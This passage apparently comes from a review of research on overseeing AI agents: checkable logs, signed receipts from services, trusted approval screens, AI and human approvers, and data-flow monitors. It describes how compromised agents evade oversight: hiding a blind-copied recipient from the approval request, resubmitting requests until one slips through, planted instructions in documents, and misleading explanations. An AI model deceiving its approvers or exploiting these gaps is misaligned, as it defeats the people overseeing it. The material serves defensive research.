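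Reading a log carefully was a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked readers to identify the altered logs without seeing the outside log. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

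The outside log can be wrong too. In one test, the harness changed a failed result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the log of messages contained the false result. The log of programs still recorded the failure in all 11 runs where one occurred. But it keeps only a code for how each program ended, not its full output, so it could miss a subtler falsification.

Whoever runs the outside log could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues compared their log with the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and the records matched exactly. An overseer who suspects the provider would need another source to check the log against.

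### Receipts from the services an agent uses

An agent's owner often doesn't control the computer that the agent runs on, and so can't install an outside log there. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent uses should issue signed receipts instead. The proposed system, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent carries an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
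2. When the agent makes a request, the service verifies the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of what it received and returned.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log designed to expose any later change.
5. The owner retrieves the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

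The agent holds none of the services' keys, so it can't forge a receipt. Creating one takes about half a millisecond of computing time.

If an agent pays a bill through a bank that issues receipts and sends a customer file through an email service that doesn't, the owner gets a genuine receipt for the payment and nothing for the email, just as if the agent had never sent it. Actions on the agent's own machine, such as deleting files, produce no receipts either. A service could also conspire with the company running the agent. The public log's operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would be valid. Publishing the receipts in several independent logs would make withholding them harder.

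Receipts contain hashes instead of the messages, which protects privacy but limits their use. If the email service had taken part, the owner would know that the agent had sent something, but could not read the message from the receipt.

According to Figuera, no service has adopted the system, and services have little reason to. But many keep records for their own purposes, such as bank statements. An overseer could already compare those records with the agent's log for the few actions that matter most.

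Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, describe software that registers every experiment run under it, including the failures, with an outside service that holds the signing key. This makes it harder for researchers to publish only their best run, but it has the same limit, because the software can't register experiments that they run without it.

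### Who draws the approval screen

Records help an overseer after an action has happened, whereas an approval step can stop it beforehand. Bybit's signers could have stopped the wrong transaction, but they approved it because the web page they relied on displayed a different one.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an AI agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker has taken over the agent, and the email it prepares also blind-copies an outsider. When the agent asks the user to approve the email, it mentions the boss but leaves out the outsider. The user has no reason to refuse, however carefully they read the request.

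Trusted rendering removes the agent's control over the description. Separate software, which the agent can't influence, intercepts the pending email, reads the recipient fields and draws the approval screen from them. The user sees both addresses at the top. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.

An accurate screen is of little use if a different action can run once the user has approved. Effect binding prevents this. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the separate software puts the action into a standard form, stores it and computes a hash, which in simplified form is

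h = H(tool, all arguments, session, expiry time)

The user's phone signs h together with a single-use number, and the software then runs the stored action once. If the agent sends different arguments, their hash doesn't match h and nothing runs. European banks must similarly tie an approval to the amount and payee, but here the approval covers every detail of the action.

Neither protection is enough on its own. Binding alone would still let the user give a valid approval for an email whose second recipient they never saw. If the system has only trusted rendering, the agent could send a different email after the user approves the right one.

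Kodathala and colleagues also tested the approval features of existing agent software. In the eight systems where they could measure how firmly an approval was tied to the action, three tied it firmly, one did so partly, and four let the action change after approval. They could check seven systems for a limit on how many requests an agent could make, and none had one.

### Fifteen models as approvers

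Some products now send approval requests to an AI model. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current models on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that might look suspicious.

| | Agent's own description | Independently drawn screen |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless near misses refused | 0% | 16% |

All 15 models approved the email with the hidden recipient when they read the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the independent screen. For several kinds of attack, the agent's description contained no clue, so no approver could have done better. The jump from 30% to 98% is therefore mainly evidence that approvers need the facts, and weaker evidence of how well these models judge them.

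The 16% refusal rate for harmless requests is probably too high. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited placeholder text that the researchers had used in some messages. Without those, the rate would be about 2%. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, an approver with these error rates would still refuse about 20 harmless requests for every attack it stopped, or about 160 at the 16% rate. Everyday requests probably look less suspicious than the near misses, which would reduce both numbers.

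Asking for approval on a separate phone added no measurable benefit beyond a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. But none of the experiments let an attacker take over that computer's display, which is the main threat a phone would guard against. There would be good reason to use a phone if the agent had administrator access to its overseer's computer.

Repeated requests remained a problem. In simulations with an imperfect approver, an agent that kept asking always succeeded when its requests were unlimited, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when they were limited. If an approver wrongly approves a quarter of bad requests and each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³).

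In another simulation, the approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. Attacks with a false explanation succeeded 54% of the time, whether or not the rest of the screen was accurate. Removing the explanation cut the success rate to 5%. The 15 models did about equally well with and without the explanation.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers using formulas with assumed error rates and did not test real people, so evidence of what people do with an accurate screen has to come from other studies.

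### What people approve when the description is accurate

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Everyone saw accurate descriptions of the actions in plain language.

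| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 40% |
| An AI model first, then the person if the model was unsure | 10.0 | 46% |
| Rules the person had set in advance | 10.9 | 60% |

People who approved each action individually still let through 40% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals were harmless. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and the figure is about 32% without it. Some may also have wanted the lounge pass. But about a third approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which suggests that accurate information often isn't enough.

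Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people stricter. When they set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later and not at random, so the comparison is weaker than in a fully randomised trial.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts at work and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. An accurate approval screen can therefore still be useless if it shows only the command.

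A compromised agent can also do harm without asking to do anything suspicious. If a hidden note in a résumé leads it to recommend the wrong job candidate, a trusted screen has no hidden recipient to reveal. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents under an attacker's control on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Warnings worked best when they interrupted people and were easy to check.

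### Showing the combined effect of several actions

An action can be harmless in itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so even an accurate screen tied to that exact action would give the user no reason to worry.

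Their remedy is a monitor that records which files and data each new file came from. The approval screen shows the user's original restriction, a notice that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, and links to the evidence. The user decides whether the attachment breaks the restriction.

The researchers tested this with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four screens. Everyone judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

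| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

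Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the final step, from the log to the combined effect, is less certain. The estimated improvement after adjustment was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen, so one sentence may not be enough to explain a long chain. Half of the requests were unsafe, and people who rarely see unsafe requests may be less alert.

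The monitor could also block actions without a person, which cut the number of runs that ended in a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one model and from 58 to 7 with another. With both models, the agents completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. Automatic blocking suits rules that software can check, which leaves people more time for uncertain cases.

Hossain and colleagues did not test what people do when the monitor's statement is wrong. This matters because the monitor can combine only the events it has recorded. It caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps when its records were complete, and 64% when some were missing.
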